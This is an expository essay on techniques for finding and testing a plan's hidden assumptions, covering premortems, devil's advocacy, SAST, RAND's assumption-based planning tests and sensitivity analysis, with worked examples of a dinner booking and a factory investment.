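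Some organisations find the written list a problem. Miller and Rosenblum (2017) warn that the results of premortems on American national security strategy might leak to the press or Congress and undermine support for the strategy. They also warn that participants could use the exercise to water a plan down or delay it in a futile effort to remove all risk. They have therefore run premortems quietly, in a small trusted group and without a written record. This makes it easier to be candid, but the group has no list to review three months later. Such a group is also likely to share the assumptions of the people who wrote the strategy.

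### What the premortem experiments measured

Writers on management often claim that imagining an outcome makes people 30 per cent better at finding the reasons for it. A Saylor Academy textbook repeats the claim, and Klein himself wrote in 2007 that the gain was in the ability to "correctly identify" reasons. The figure comes from Mitchell, Russo and Pennington (1989), who studied how people explain events.

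Collins compared the claim with the original finding. Mitchell and colleagues asked some people to imagine that an event had certainly happened and others to consider that it might happen. Those who imagined it as certain gave about 30 per cent more reasons. The researchers did not assess the quality of the reasons, so their result does not support the word "correctly" in the claim. The extra reasons could be insightful, trivial or restatements of earlier ones. They give a team more chances to find a hidden premise only if they differ in kind from the reasons that come to mind first.

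Later researchers mostly measured confidence. Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) gave 178 university students a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu epidemic and assigned them to five conditions. Some students did a premortem, while others listed pros and cons, or only cons. According to Collins, the premortem lowered confidence in the plan about twice as much as either kind of list. The students then proposed solutions, and confidence recovered most among those who had done the premortem. Veinott and colleagues attribute the initial fall to the combination of certainty that the plan had failed and concentration on reasons for failure.

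Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar pattern with 53 students and a plan for dealing with a security breach at a university. Students who imagined the plan had failed lost more confidence in it than those who imagined it had succeeded or who did an unrelated task. In another experiment, with 43 students, confidence did not differ significantly between those who did the premortem alone and those who did it in groups, but an experiment that small could easily miss a moderate difference.

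Lower confidence is welcome if the planners were overconfident, as planners often are, but it is poor evidence that anyone found the flaw. A vivid story of disaster might also make people doubt a good plan. The recovery in confidence after the solutions shows only that the students felt better about the plan, since nobody carried it out to see whether they were right.

When people imagine failure, they may also look for causes that excuse them. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, 2021), a poster presented with Annie Duke and Maurice Schweitzer, reports three experiments and a pilot with 2,345 participants in all, who predicted basketball playoffs or fantasy football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Imagining a bad result reduced confidence, especially compared with imagining a good one. But it also led people to blame things outside their control, such as the weather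 or bad luck, more than their own skill or effort. The groups did not differ in what they then did to improve their results.

These participants were judging their own performance, and a team reviewing a shared plan might behave differently. The bias would also have a mixed effect on a search for assumptions. RAND's analysts were mainly interested in matters beyond the Army's control, and people who blame outside causes are at least considering matters of that kind. But they are less likely to write down that the plan assumes they are competent to carry it out.

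The most relevant experiment used experienced participants and a problem with a known answer. Gallop, Willy and Bischoff (2016) divided 101 programme managers and engineers into teams of four to six and trained each team in either brainstorming or the premortem. Every team received the same scenario, based on a historical case. The plan was to fit a torpedo with a proximity fuse, which sets off the charge near the target. Earlier versions had used only a contact fuse. The teams had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes.

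A panel of senior academics scored the risks for creativity and plausibility without knowing which technique a team had used. Collins reports that the premortem teams produced significantly more risks that scored above 70 on both scales, and made better changes to the plan. They were also better at finding the risks that the people in the historical case had missed, with serious consequences. This is evidence that a premortem can help a team find a decisive premise that earlier planners overlooked. But the study used only one scenario. It would be good to repeat it on several others, including plans with no serious flaw, to check that premortem teams don't predict disaster for every plan.

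### Attacking the plan or building another

A devil's advocate is someone the group appoints to argue against its preferred plan. The advocate looks for weak evidence, bad inferences and doubtful assumptions, but does not have to propose anything better. In dialectical inquiry, people identify the plan's assumptions, replace them with plausible opposites, and build the best counter-plan they can from these. The two sides then debate in front of the decision-makers, or among themselves, and try to agree on which assumptions to keep.

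The manufacturer in Dewar's example, which plans to rebuild its factory because a competitor is about to undercut it, illustrates the difference. A devil's advocate might argue that rebuilding stretches the company's finances and that a rise in interest rates would ruin it. A team doing dialectical inquiry would start by assuming that rates will rise, and might also assume that customers care more about quick delivery than about price. On those assumptions, the company should keep the old factory, borrow little and spend its money on faster delivery. The managers now have to explain why they believe that customers care mostly about price. They may never have noticed making that assumption, and the devil's advocate had no particular reason to bring it up.

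Mason (1969), in *A Dialectical Approach to Strategic Planning*, proposed the method because he thought existing techniques often failed either to expose the assumptions behind a plan so that managers could reconsider them, or to suggest new and more relevant ones. A critic who only attacks a plan exposes its assumptions but leaves managers to find the replacements. However, a counter-plan takes a good deal of work, and Cosier argues that a devil's advocate may give managers the benefits without one.

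Laboratory experiments on this question have produced conflicting results. Many used a task in which people learn to predict a number from several imperfect clues. Schweiger et al. found signs that the order in which people saw the material could affect the results, and questioned whether earlier experimenters had reproduced either method properly. The task is also very different from planning because participants are given all the clues, so it hardly tests whether they can find an unstated assumption.

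Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) came closer by having groups work on a strategic decision using dialectical inquiry, devil's advocacy or consensus, then assessing the quality of both their assumptions and their recommendations. Groups using either method of structured conflict produced better assumptions and recommendations than the consensus groups, and dialectical inquiry led to better assumptions than devil's advocacy. But members of the consensus groups were more satisfied, more willing to go on working together and readier to accept their group's decision. Structured conflict may therefore have a drawback for an organisation that needs its staff to carry out a plan with conviction.

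Studies have not consistently found an advantage for dialectical inquiry. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex, poorly defined planning task, and the groups with devil's advocates produced the better assumptions. They also sorted participants by cognitive complexity, roughly how many distinct dimensions a person uses to think about a problem, to see whether the methods suited some groups better than others.

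Schwenk (1990) statistically pooled the earlier experiments in a meta-analysis and found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on an expert's recommendation with no formal criticism. The evidence for dialectical inquiry was less clear. A planning group short of time can reasonably start with a critic, and develop a counter-plan when it suspects that its whole view of the situation might be wrong.

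The ratings in these experiments are a better measure than a count of reasons, because judges assessed the quality of the assumptions. But a judge can give a high mark to a well-expressed assumption that everybody in the group already had in mind, and a group could score well on 20 sensible assumptions while missing the one that would have made the plan fail. To test whether groups find that assumption, an experimenter would need a case with a known fatal premise, as Gallop and colleagues had for the torpedo.

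### Opposing groups and a shared map

Mason, Ian Mitroff and Jim Emshoff turned the dialectical idea into a procedure for whole organisations called strategic assumption surfacing and testing (SAST). The Institute for Manufacturing's *Strategic Assumptions Surfacing and Testing* describes groups of six to eight people. Members are chosen so that they get on well within their group, while the groups differ as much as possible in knowledge and outlook. Each group takes a different policy or point of view. RealKM (2020) adds that at least one other group should clearly challenge each group's perspective.

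Each group then lists its assumptions stakeholder by stakeholder. A stakeholder is anyone with an interest in the plan or the power to affect it, such as customers, suppliers, staff, banks or regulators. In *Assumptional Analysis*, Kilmann, who helped to develop the method in a 1979 paper with Mitroff and Emshoff, has members ask what would have to be true of each stakeholder for the group's conclusion to be as convincing as possible. They write down the answer even if it looks ridiculous, and consider later whether it is true. Dewar suggests that planners ask a similar question about their decisions, but going through the stakeholders one at a time prompts people to think about parties they would otherwise forget.

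The list of stakeholders is also limiting, since weather and technology are not stakeholders in the usual sense. But Kilmann's definition of an assumption includes what people take for granted about nature, time and luck, so a careful group can add assumptions about these.

To shorten the list, the group asks for each assumption whether it would matter to the issue if the opposite were true. If not, they drop it. They place the rest on a chart with two scales, importance and certainty. The table shows how the manufacturer's managers might fill in the chart. The entries are invented, but what the group does with each follows the Institute for Manufacturing's account.

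| | Fairly certain | Uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| **Important** | The competitor will match the product's quality. (Build the plan on it.) | Banks will keep interest rates stable for three years. (Investigate.) |
| **Less important** | Local officials will support the new factory. (Probably drop.) | The trade press will admire the design. (Probably drop.) |

The groups meet, and a spokesperson from each presents its chart. At first the others may ask only for clarification, so that nobody argues before all the charts are on view. Then the participants combine the assumptions and debate them. They adopt those they agree on and try to reword the contentious ones until everyone can accept them. If they can't agree on an assumption, they record it in a planning book as an issue to research, along with what they know about it and what information they intend to collect.

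Gass and Harris (2001), in *Strategic assumption surfacing and testing (SAST)*, describe the aim of the debate as a compromise on assumptions that leads to a strategy all participants support. This is a weak point of the method. Two departments can sensibly compromise on a budget, but if one expects rates to stay flat and the other expects them to double, an agreement on a modest rise may not reflect anybody's evidence. The planning book is then the better outcome, provided somebody does the research before the decision.

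The importance scale corresponds closely to RAND's load-bearing test, but SAST's certainty scale is less like RAND's test of vulnerability. A SAST group rates how sure it is now that an assumption is true, while vulnerability depends on what could happen before the planning horizon. The managers might be certain that rates are stable today and still have no idea whether they will be stable in the third year. A group that rates certainty without a date in mind could wrongly classify that assumption as certain and rely on it when deciding to build the factory.

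Kilmann's version of the scale can also mislead readers. It runs from 50/50 to complete certainty that an assumption is either true or false, so an assumption that is almost certainly false sits in the same column as one that is almost certainly true. Kilmann regards this as a strength, because groups are sometimes astonished to find a false assumption among their important certainties, and can then correct it. But anyone reading the chart has to know which assumptions are the false ones. In RAND's method, an assumption that is almost certainly false has already failed, and the planners would have to change the plan.

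Kilmann's best example is a nine-hour workshop for 20 specialists in organisational change. He divided them into three groups by speciality: human resources, which matches people to jobs; organisational development, which deals with culture and relationships; and organisational design, which deals with formal structure. The stakeholders the groups listed overlapped by about 95 per cent, but the groups were surprised by how much their assumptions about those stakeholders differed. Two people from each group then compared the assumptions and concluded that each speciality assumed the other two had already done their work in the client's organisation. The human resources specialists, for example, assumed that the culture was already healthy and the structure already sound.

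That assumption is implicit and load-bearing, and given how many change programmes fail, it is probably often false. The specialists would have had trouble finding it by questioning one another within their own groups, where nobody had much reason to doubt it. It came to light when people who worked on culture and structure saw how the others took both for granted. Kilmann admits that he has no scientific results from the workshop, and he is not neutral, since he helped develop the method. Still, a count of reasons would miss this kind of discovery.

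### Whether pretended disagreement works

Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist who studies dissent, argues that a devil's advocate is a poor substitute for somebody who really disagrees. *How to make the best decisions* (Spirituality & Health, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants deliberated over how much compensation to award in a case. Each participant believed she was exchanging arguments with other people, but the experimenters had programmed all the arguments in advance. Two of the supposed people shared her preference for a low award, and a third either agreed too or argued for a high one.

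Some participants understood that this dissenter sincerely wanted a high award. Others knew that the experimenter had asked the dissenter to play devil's advocate. The arguments were word for word the same. Afterwards, participants wrote down their thoughts about the case, and the researchers counted these thoughts and noted which were the participants' own and which paraphrased somebody else. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001) report in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* that the devil's advocate seemed mainly to prompt people to bolster their initial view, and did not lead them to think in new directions. Artner and colleagues cite research in which a devil's advocate made people more confident in their preferred hypothesis.

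Nemeth and colleagues then tested whether the technique had done poorly because nobody knew what the advocate really thought. They compared an advocate whose real opinion matched the assigned position, one whose real opinion was different, and one whose opinion was unknown. They also measured the quantity and quality of people's solutions, as well as their thoughts. The sincere dissenter did better than all three advocates. Nemeth's explanation, in an interview for Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that people can't really argue with someone who is pretending, whereas a person who truly believes something different stimulates their thinking.

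Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey (2002), in *Productive conflict in group decision making*, found a similar difference among 201 employees and managers from businesses and public organisations. They formed groups of three in which either everyone already favoured the same option or one member favoured another, and had some groups use devil's advocacy. They then looked at what further information the groups sought. People tend to choose information that supports the option they already prefer. Real disagreement countered this tendency better than devil's advocacy did, and confidence seemed to explain much of the effect. A group that collects only supporting information will probably not find the fact that shows its hidden premise to be false.

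Defenders of devil's advocacy can point out that these researchers compared it with something better, while people who recommend it usually compare it with no criticism at all. Schwenk found that it worked better than relying on an unchallenged expert. *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, a dissertation that drew on a random sample of more than 2,000 studies, found moderate to strong evidence for devil's advocacy and concluded that conflict tends to improve analysis. Both findings are compatible with Nemeth's, except for her evidence that an advocate can harden a group's original view. If that happens often, a group might be worse off with a pretend critic than with none, because its members would believe they had tested the plan.

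Nemeth's design also leaves out part of a good devil's advocate's job, which is finding new evidence. The experimenters kept the arguments identical, which was the right way to isolate the effect of sincerity. Outside the laboratory, an advocate with a week and access to the files might discover that a supplier has no spare capacity, and the managers would have to respond whatever the advocate privately believed. A sincere critic might search harder, but the experiments do not show how the two would compare.

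Managers cannot order sincere dissent, and a group whose members all hold the same premise has no dissenter when it most needs one. But managers can choose who comes to the meeting. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues created real disagreement by finding out what people preferred and grouping them accordingly, and a SAST facilitator does something similar with whole groups. A manager could ask for each person's view in private before anyone has announced a favourite, and make sure that those who disagree with the plan are in the room when the team reviews it. If no one disagrees, the manager can look for a sincere critic outside the group.

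## Telling load-bearing assumptions from vulnerable ones

Reading a plan, questioning its authors and staging arguments can produce a very long list of assumptions. RAND and the Army's planners wrote down 23 for Army 21 and about a hundred for Force XXI. Nobody can watch or prepare for that many, and most don't need it. Planners pick out the ones that do by testing whether each assumption is load-bearing and whether it is vulnerable.

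In the 1993 version of the method, planners tested whether assumptions were load-bearing while still listing them. By 2002 Dewar had moved this test to the second step, alongside the test of vulnerability. The change fits the CIA primer's advice to collect assumptions before discarding any. Judging what would happen to a plan if an assumption failed takes someone who knows the plan well. For the vulnerability test, Dewar and colleagues think it almost better to have outsiders suggest how the world might change.

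### Supposing that the assumption is false

To test whether an assumption is load-bearing, planners suppose it is false and ask whether they would have to change the plan significantly. Dewar's field is mathematics, where axioms play much the same role as a plan's assumptions. Mathematicians learn what an axiom contributes by dropping it and seeing which theorems they can still prove.

The draft Army 21 concept assumed that the Army would fight alongside the forces of other nations. Dewar and colleagues judged that the Army would operate the same way if it had to fight a war alone, so this assumption is not load-bearing. The concept also assumed that American long-range weapons would be militarily effective. That assumption is load-bearing, because the concept is in serious trouble if those weapons are ineffective.

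The result for allies looks odd because the Army had spent a great deal of money and energy preparing to fight alongside them, but the concept only made room for allies and could work without them. This sort of confusion is probably why Dewar replaced "important" with "load-bearing" in 2002. Fighting with allies is important in the ordinary sense, and a general who heard RAND call it unimportant could easily have taken this as a verdict on NATO. A load-bearing wall is one that holds the building up, regardless of how much was spent on it.

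The result also depends on how completely the planners negate the assumption. RAND's analysts supposed that the Army would fight without allies in some instance. If they had supposed that it would never have allies again, the answer might well have been different. The Army would at least have stopped paying to prepare to fight alongside allies, and it would have had to reach distant wars without anyone else's ports and airfields. Planners can test both a mild failure and a complete one, and record which of them breaks the plan.

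Planners learn little from negation if the plan contains no hard choices. RAND tried its method on an early version of the Army Modernization Memorandum, which ranked all the equipment improvements the Army should consider as if money were unlimited. The analysts found only very general assumptions, because the list covered almost anything that could happen. An army that can buy everything doesn't have to change its purchases when an assumption fails. Dewar and colleagues concluded that planners have to make the difficult choices before anyone can find the assumptions behind them.

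### Looking for what could overturn it

The test of vulnerability starts from the planning horizon, which planners have to set before they begin unless a higher headquarters sets it for them. For Army 21 it was 25 to 30 years away. Almost any assumption about politics or technology could fail in that time, so the test removes few of them and planners have to rely on the negation test to shorten the list. For a dinner on Friday, the vulnerability test removes a much larger share of the assumptions.

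The planners then collect what Dewar and colleagues call elements of change. These are events or conditions that differ from today's, could plausibly come about within the planning horizon, and bear on the organisation and its plans. The last two criteria take judgment, and people tend to leave too much out. Technologists, for example, often underestimate how quickly things can change. Swiss watchmakers made the first digital watch but, in the RAND account, dismissed it as a curiosity with no real bearing on their trade, and the Japanese came to dominate the market.

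RAND's planners accept ideas about what might change from any source, including trends, historical parallels, simulations, games, expert opinion and gut feelings, as long as nobody treats a trend as a prediction. They then look for elements of change that would make each load-bearing assumption false. One is enough to mark the assumption as vulnerable, but they try to find all the different ways it could fail.

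### Asleep for thirty years

The RAND team collected elements of change for Army 21 with a Delphi exercise, a method RAND had devised to gather a group's opinion without letting one dominant member sway the rest. Organisers question people individually, show everybody the replies, and then question them again. Most users want the experts to converge on an answer, but the team mainly wanted to explore the subject more widely than one or two people could.

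The team asked each expert to imagine waking after 30 years of sleep, knowing nothing about the new world except that there had been no major nuclear war. The expert had to guess the Army's roles, missions and way of fighting, assuming that these suited the times. Before guessing, the expert could ask ten yes-or-no questions about the world, none of which could depend on the answer to another.

Dewar and colleagues chose this odd set-up because military planners habitually extrapolated from current events. Planners who imagine they have slept for 30 years have no current events to extrapolate from, and yes-or-no questions push them towards concrete features of the future.

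In the first of three rounds, each expert independently wrote ten questions. In the second, they saw everybody's questions and each wrote a new set of ten. In the third, they ranked their own questions and explained how each related to a change in the Army's operational concept. Sixteen people began and 14 finished. All worked at RAND, though nearly half were serving Army officers on a fellowship there. The group had experience of the State Department, the Pentagon and the Congressional Budget Office.

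The experts could ask about the future without predicting it. An expert who asked whether the United Nations had become strong enough to enforce its decisions implied only that this was possible and that the answer would matter to the Army. Nobody asked about things that were practically certain, such as whether the sun still rose.

The team then matched the questions to the assumptions in discussion sessions. Dewar and colleagues admit that they had no systematic procedure for this and describe it as a creative process. They kept four pairs, paraphrased in the table. Each pair has a main question and a second question that helped the team picture the future it had in mind.

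| Assumption | Main question | Second question |
|---|---|---|
| The Army will go on playing a primary role in keeping the world stable. | Is the United States still the world's policeman, alone or nearly so? | Has the United Nations become united and well armed enough to enforce sanctions? |
| The United States will have at least rough parity in surveillance, long-range weapons and mobility. | Does any nation have forces that could threaten the United States or its policy? | Is there a rival superpower, such as Russia, a rearmed Japan or a risen Brazil, that could destroy the United States? |
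| The draft concept will cover most of the Army's operations. | Has the Army taken on more missions at home? | Are there environmental threats so severe that the United States might intervene to deal with them? |
| American long-range weapons will be militarily effective. | Have there been breakthroughs in weapons, propulsion or transport? | Do armies still fight mainly with projectile weapons? |

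Answering the questions doesn't show whether an assumption has failed. A country could threaten the United States without matching its long-range weapons, and a breakthrough in propulsion could make American missiles better. Someone has to work out how a given answer would break the assumption. The team did this afterwards by building a fictional world around each pair.

### Could happen and will happen

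Analysts tend to slip from considering what could happen in the future to considering only what they expect to happen. Dewar and colleagues ask planners to resist this, and their best argument is the end of the Cold War.

For decades the U.S. Army assumed that it would keep large forces in Europe. Any of five events could have made that assumption fail: an enemy could have overrun the continent, European governments could have asked the Americans to leave, American voters could have forced a withdrawal, the United States could have disbanded its army, or the threat could have disappeared. The threat did disappear, though planners would not have picked that as the most plausible of the five.

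Planners who had ranked these possibilities by likelihood and kept only the top two would still have marked the assumption as vulnerable, but they would have prepared for the wrong failure. An army needs more tanks if an invader has driven it out of Europe, but if it goes home because nobody threatens Europe, it needs a new reason to have as many as it does. It is therefore worth recording every plausible way an assumption could fail.

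People can also reject a possibility before they rank it. Dewar opens his book with a group of American officers who meet in 1940 to identify events that could plausibly lead to war. One of them suggests a Japanese air attack on a naval base in Hawaii, and the others dismiss the idea without considering it.

RAND's planners consider only plausible events, and plausibility is a rough judgment of likelihood. They exclude a meteorite hitting the restaurant, for example, even though it could happen. But they only judge whether each event's likelihood is above a low threshold. This is easier than ranking five unlikely events by likelihood, and getting the order wrong does less damage.

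Planners also have to repeat the test, because an assumption's vulnerability changes over time. In 1987, Dewar thought America's lead in long-range weapons was a reasonable assumption but by no means guaranteed. By 2002, he considered it more secure and somewhat less relevant.

### Tests in American military doctrine

Military staffs test their assumptions too, but for a different purpose. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publications Planning Series* lists Joint Publication 5-0, *Joint Planning*, as the keystone American doctrine on planning operations that involve several services. It is official advice, and a commander's judgment takes precedence over it. According to Small Wars Journal's *Facts and Assumptions at the Theater Strategic and Operational Levels of War*, a primer for planning groups, the doctrine defines an assumption as a supposition about the present or future that planners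 presume true because they lack facts. It must be "logical, realistic, and essential for planning to continue."

Requiring an assumption to be logical does not establish whether it is load-bearing or vulnerable, the two properties RAND uses. A logical assumption may be trivial, or its failure may be fatal to the plan.

"Realistic" is the closest term to the opposite of "vulnerable," but it is about what is sensible to believe now, as is the certainty scale in strategic assumption surfacing and testing. RAND's planners ask instead what could happen before the end of the planning period.

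"Essential for planning to continue" comes closest to load-bearing, but it concerns the process of planning, while the negation test concerns the plan itself. A host has to assume some arrival time to book a table, although arriving ten minutes late will not spoil the evening. Conversely, the seafood assumption is load-bearing, but the host could finish the plan without ever thinking of it.

Staffs use the doctrine's three tests to decide which suppositions they may rely on, whereas RAND's planners look for the dangerous ones. An assumption can pass all three tests and still be one that RAND is looking for.

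In *The Joker Is Wild* (2011), Jeffery Marshall, a retired brigadier general and former deputy director of plans at US European Command, criticised the doctrine's 2006 edition. That edition required assumptions to be valid, but Marshall points out that neither it nor any other doctrinal publication gave a method for deciding whether an assumption was valid, much less how critical it was. His example of what can go wrong is the Schlieffen Plan, Germany's plan for the opening of the First World War, which wrongly assumed that Britain would stay out and that France would fall in six weeks.

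Marshall also objected to how staffs handled assumptions after writing the plan. The 2006 edition advised them to try to resolve all assumptions before issuing the operation order, which could suggest that nobody had to manage them afterward. But commanders make decisions with incomplete information throughout an operation, and they fill the gaps with assumptions, many of them unstated. Marshall wanted staffs to keep a table linking each assumption to the decision it affects and the information that would confirm or refute it, and to review the table in regular briefings.

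For testing assumptions, Marshall proposed colour-coded scales. The next table sets his main ones beside the other tests.

| Test | Who uses it | Property it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Would we have to change the plan significantly if this were false? | RAND | Load-bearing |
| Could a plausible event overturn it within the horizon? | RAND | Vulnerable |
| Is it logical? | Joint doctrine | Neither |
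| Is it realistic? | Joint doctrine | Vulnerable, in part |
| Is it essential for planning to continue? | Joint doctrine | Load-bearing, in part |
| Criticality: would its failure wreck the plan, or only call for a minor alternative? | Marshall | Load-bearing |
| Operational risk: would the mission fail, or only suffer? | Marshall | Load-bearing |
| Probability: how likely is it to be true? | Marshall | Vulnerable, in part |
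| Sensitivity: does a small change produce a large shift? | Marshall | Some of each |

Marshall's scale for sensitivity is hard to use because he describes it in two ways. In one passage, sensitivity is how easily changes in the world would alter the assumption, which is vulnerability. Elsewhere, it is how much those changes would alter the outcome, which also depends on how load-bearing the assumption is. Two officers could therefore follow his instructions and give the same assumption different colours.

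Marshall also suggests that planners may be able to eliminate an assumption that is extremely unlikely to be true, but this is dangerous if the plan depends on it. In one of his examples, a plan to evacuate civilians from a foreign country may depend on chartered aircraft, which may not be available if the country is hostile. If the staff deletes the assumption that the aircraft will come and leaves the rest of the plan alone, the plan still needs them. The staff can safely delete the assumption only after finding another way to move the people.

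### Ranking by risk

If too many assumptions pass both of RAND's tests, Dewar and colleagues rank them by risk, roughly how load-bearing an assumption is multiplied by the probability that it will fail within the planning horizon. They are as reluctant to cut the list here as at the first step, because the threat in Europe once looked so unlikely to disappear that the assumption it would persist was an obvious candidate for deletion.

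RAND gave no numbers for this multiplication, so here is an example using the dinner. Suppose it succeeds if the guest comes (A) and there is somewhere to sit, either on the patio if the evening is dry (B) or indoors if a table is free (C). The host has not reserved an indoor table. If A has a probability of 0.9, B 0.6 and C 0.7, and the three are independent, the chance of having nowhere to sit is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12, so the chance of having somewhere is 0.88. The dinner then succeeds with probability 0.9 × 0.88 = 0.792.

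| Assumption | Probability that it holds | Success if it holds | Success if it fails | Drop | Gain from making it certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the guest comes | 0.9 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.88 | 0.088 |
| B: the evening is dry | 0.6 | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.27 | 0.108 |
| C: an indoor table is free | 0.7 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.108 |

The drop measures how load-bearing each assumption is: the chance of success when the assumption holds minus the chance when it fails. The last column shows how much the host could raise the overall chance of success, 0.792, by making that assumption certain. This gain, a numerical version of RAND's notion of risk, equals the drop multiplied by the assumption's probability of failure. For the guest, it is 0.88 × 0.1 = 0.088.

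That the guest will come is by far the most load-bearing assumption, but the host gains more by securing a place to sit. B and C tie because making either one certain guarantees a seat, which leaves only the 0.1 chance that the guest won't come. The host can't control the weather but can reserve an indoor table with a phone call.

The ranking is fragile because changing the guest's reliability from 0.9 to 0.85 would reverse it, and few people can judge reliability that finely. A drops below B and C only because its probability of 0.9 is higher than the 0.88 chance of having somewhere to sit. If the host had put the guest's reliability at 0.85, making the guest certain would gain 0.132, while making B or C certain would gain 0.102.

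The order also changes if the host can only slightly raise the chance that an assumption holds. Adding 0.05 to the chance that the guest comes raises the chance of success by 0.044, while adding 0.05 to the chance of an indoor table raises it by only 0.018. For small improvements of equal size, it is right to rank assumptions by the drop, which puts the heaviest first again. Ranking by risk is right for someone who can remove the uncertainty altogether.

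### Assumptions that fail together

The same dinner exposes a gap in the negation test. Suppose the host tests the assumptions one at a time, giving each a yes or no. If it rains, the couple will eat indoors. If the indoor tables are full, they will eat on the patio. Neither failure forces a significant change, so the host crosses out both assumptions and worries only about the guest. But if it rains and the indoor tables are full, the dinner is off. The chance of that is 0.12, higher than the 0.1 chance that the guest doesn't come.

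The numerical table gave B and C some weight because its figures include the chance that both fail, but people doing the test in their heads usually assume that everything else goes to plan.

Dewar and colleagues knew that assumptions could fail in combination but decided not to pursue it. With M vulnerable assumptions, each failing in one way, there are 2^M − 1 combinations of failures. The four pairs from Army 21 give 15, and the 13 assumptions that reviewers of Force XXI considered most important and vulnerable would give 8,191. RAND tells planners to consider each failure alone unless a specific combination clearly has effects that need special attention, on the grounds that working through all the combinations would paralyse them.

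Planners cannot prepare a response to all 8,191 futures. They can make an exception for a combination only if they have noticed it, and the negation test will not reveal it.

Safety engineers use fault trees to find such combinations. The engineer starts from the failure to be avoided and asks what would be enough to cause it, then asks the same about each cause, noting whether the causes have to occur together or whether any one of them is enough. The engineer can then read off the cut sets, which are groups of events that together guarantee the failure. A cut set is minimal if taking away any one event would leave the system working.

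The dinner has two minimal cut sets. One is the guest's absence, and the other is rain together with full tables indoors. An assumption whose failure is a minimal cut set by itself will always pass the negation test. Testing one assumption at a time misses the larger sets, which tend to appear wherever a plan has a backup. The chance that the dinner fails is 0.1 + 0.12, less the 0.012 chance that both happen, or 0.208, which agrees with the earlier figure. The calculation assumes that these events are independent, but on a wet night everybody who booked the patio will want a table indoors, so the chance of finding nowhere to sit is probably above 0.12.

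Drawing a fault tree for a whole military doctrine would be a lot of work, and the branches would be matters of opinion. Planners can get much of the benefit by asking, whenever an assumption fails the negation test, why the plan would survive without it. The dinner survives rain because there may be a table indoors. The host can then replace the assumptions about the weather and the table with one that passes the test, that there will be somewhere dry to sit.

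The question also applies to the assumption about allies. The Army could fight a war without allies, presumably because it would have enough forces of its own available. The concern is then a war without allies while the Army is already busy elsewhere.

### Who makes the judgments

Both tests depend on what people find believable. Planners who have just finished a plan may be too ready to think it would survive the failure of an assumption, and those who are sure of an assumption will struggle to think of a plausible event that could overturn it, as the CIA's analysts did before Iraq invaded Kuwait. Multiplying two such judgments to get a risk gives a number that looks exact but is no more reliable than the judgments.

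Rank can also discourage people from testing an assumption. The 2006 doctrine, as Marshall quotes it, told subordinate commanders to treat a higher headquarters' assumptions as true unless they had proof to the contrary, but also to challenge any that seemed unrealistic. An officer who doubted an assumption but had no proof would have had to decide whether raising the doubt was worth the trouble.

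The Delphi exercise removed one source of shared error by making the experts ignore current events, but their training could still influence them, and they all worked at the same institution. The people who had run the exercise and those who had helped identify the assumptions then matched the questions to the assumptions. Dewar and colleagues acknowledge that this made some bias inevitable, but they hoped they had reduced it by consulting the doctrine's authors and more than a dozen colleagues.

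The 30 years are now over. From 2001 the Army spent much of two decades fighting insurgents in Afghanistan and Iraq, and none of the four pairs is about a long war of that kind. The closest is the assumption that the draft concept would cover most of the Army's operations. Those wars arguably overturned it, but the question paired with it was about missions at home. So the team seems to have marked the right assumption as vulnerable but expected it to fail in a different way. If any of the 14 experts did ask about long wars against insurgents, the people doing the matching passed over the question, much as the officers of 1940 did with Hawaii.

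## Sensitivity analysis of plans

Planners who can write a plan as a calculation can test an assumption by changing a number and recalculating. The test depends less on their opinion of how well the plan would work if the assumption were wrong, though they still decide what goes into the calculation. The dinner with its three probabilities was a very small example. Engineers, economists and water agencies do the same with computer models that have dozens of inputs.

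### How far an assumption has to move

Take Dewar's manufacturer again, which wants to rebuild its factory because a competitor is about to undercut it. Dewar gives no figures, so the ones here are only illustrative. Rebuilding costs $100 million, which the company would borrow, and saves $4 on every unit sold. The managers expect to sell 2.5 million units a year and pay 6 per cent interest. Rebuilding would then save $10 million a year and cost $6 million in interest, so it beats keeping the old factory by $4 million a year. (To keep the sum short, suppose the new factory holds its value and the company could always sell it to repay the loan.)

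If q is sales in millions of units and r is the interest rate in per cent, the yearly advantage of rebuilding, in millions of dollars, is:

D = 4q − r

The break-even value of an assumption is the value at which another plan becomes just as good. If sales are 2.5 million, the break-even interest rate is 10 per cent. If the interest rate is 6 per cent, the break-even sales figure is 1.5 million.

Managers can find a break-even value without knowing what interest rates will do. If one manager expects 5 per cent and another expects 8, they don't need to agree, because rebuilding is the better plan at either rate. They only have to ask whether anything could plausibly push the rate to the break-even value of 10 per cent in the next three years. This is RAND's test of vulnerability applied to a specific number. If no possible value of an assumption would make another plan better, the choice between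 the plans doesn't depend on that assumption.

A break-even value compares two plans, however, so it will be falsely reassuring if managers leave out the best alternative. The manufacturer might also consider spending its money on faster delivery. If that plan is better than keeping the old factory, rebuilding will stop being the best choice well before the rate reaches 10 per cent.

### One assumption at a time

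The most common form of sensitivity analysis changes one input, holds the others at their expected values, and records what happens. Suppose the managers think sales will be between 2 and 3 million units and the interest rate between 3 and 9 per cent. Both break-even values are outside these ranges. The table shows the results for the worst value in each range.

| Sales (millions) | Interest rate | Saving ($ million) | Interest ($ million) | Advantage of rebuilding ($ million) |
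|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 6% | 10 | 6 | +4 |
| 2.0 | 6% | 8 | 6 | +2 |
| 2.5 | 9% | 10 | 9 | +1 |
| 2.0 | 9% | 8 | 9 | −1 |

A manager who varies one input at a time sees only the first three rows and concludes that rebuilding is safe. The fourth row is a loss, although both inputs are within their plausible ranges. Rain and full tables caused the same problem for the dinner, but here a careful manager can detect the loss by adding the two separate effects. Low sales cost the plan $2 million and high interest costs it $3 million, which together exceed the $4 million advantage.

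Adding the effects works only because this model is linear, meaning that a given change in one input always has the same effect, whatever its starting value and the values of the other inputs. Most models are not linear. If the company had to borrow more when sales fell, low sales and high interest together would do more damage than the sum of their separate effects, and runs that changed only one of them would not show the extra damage.

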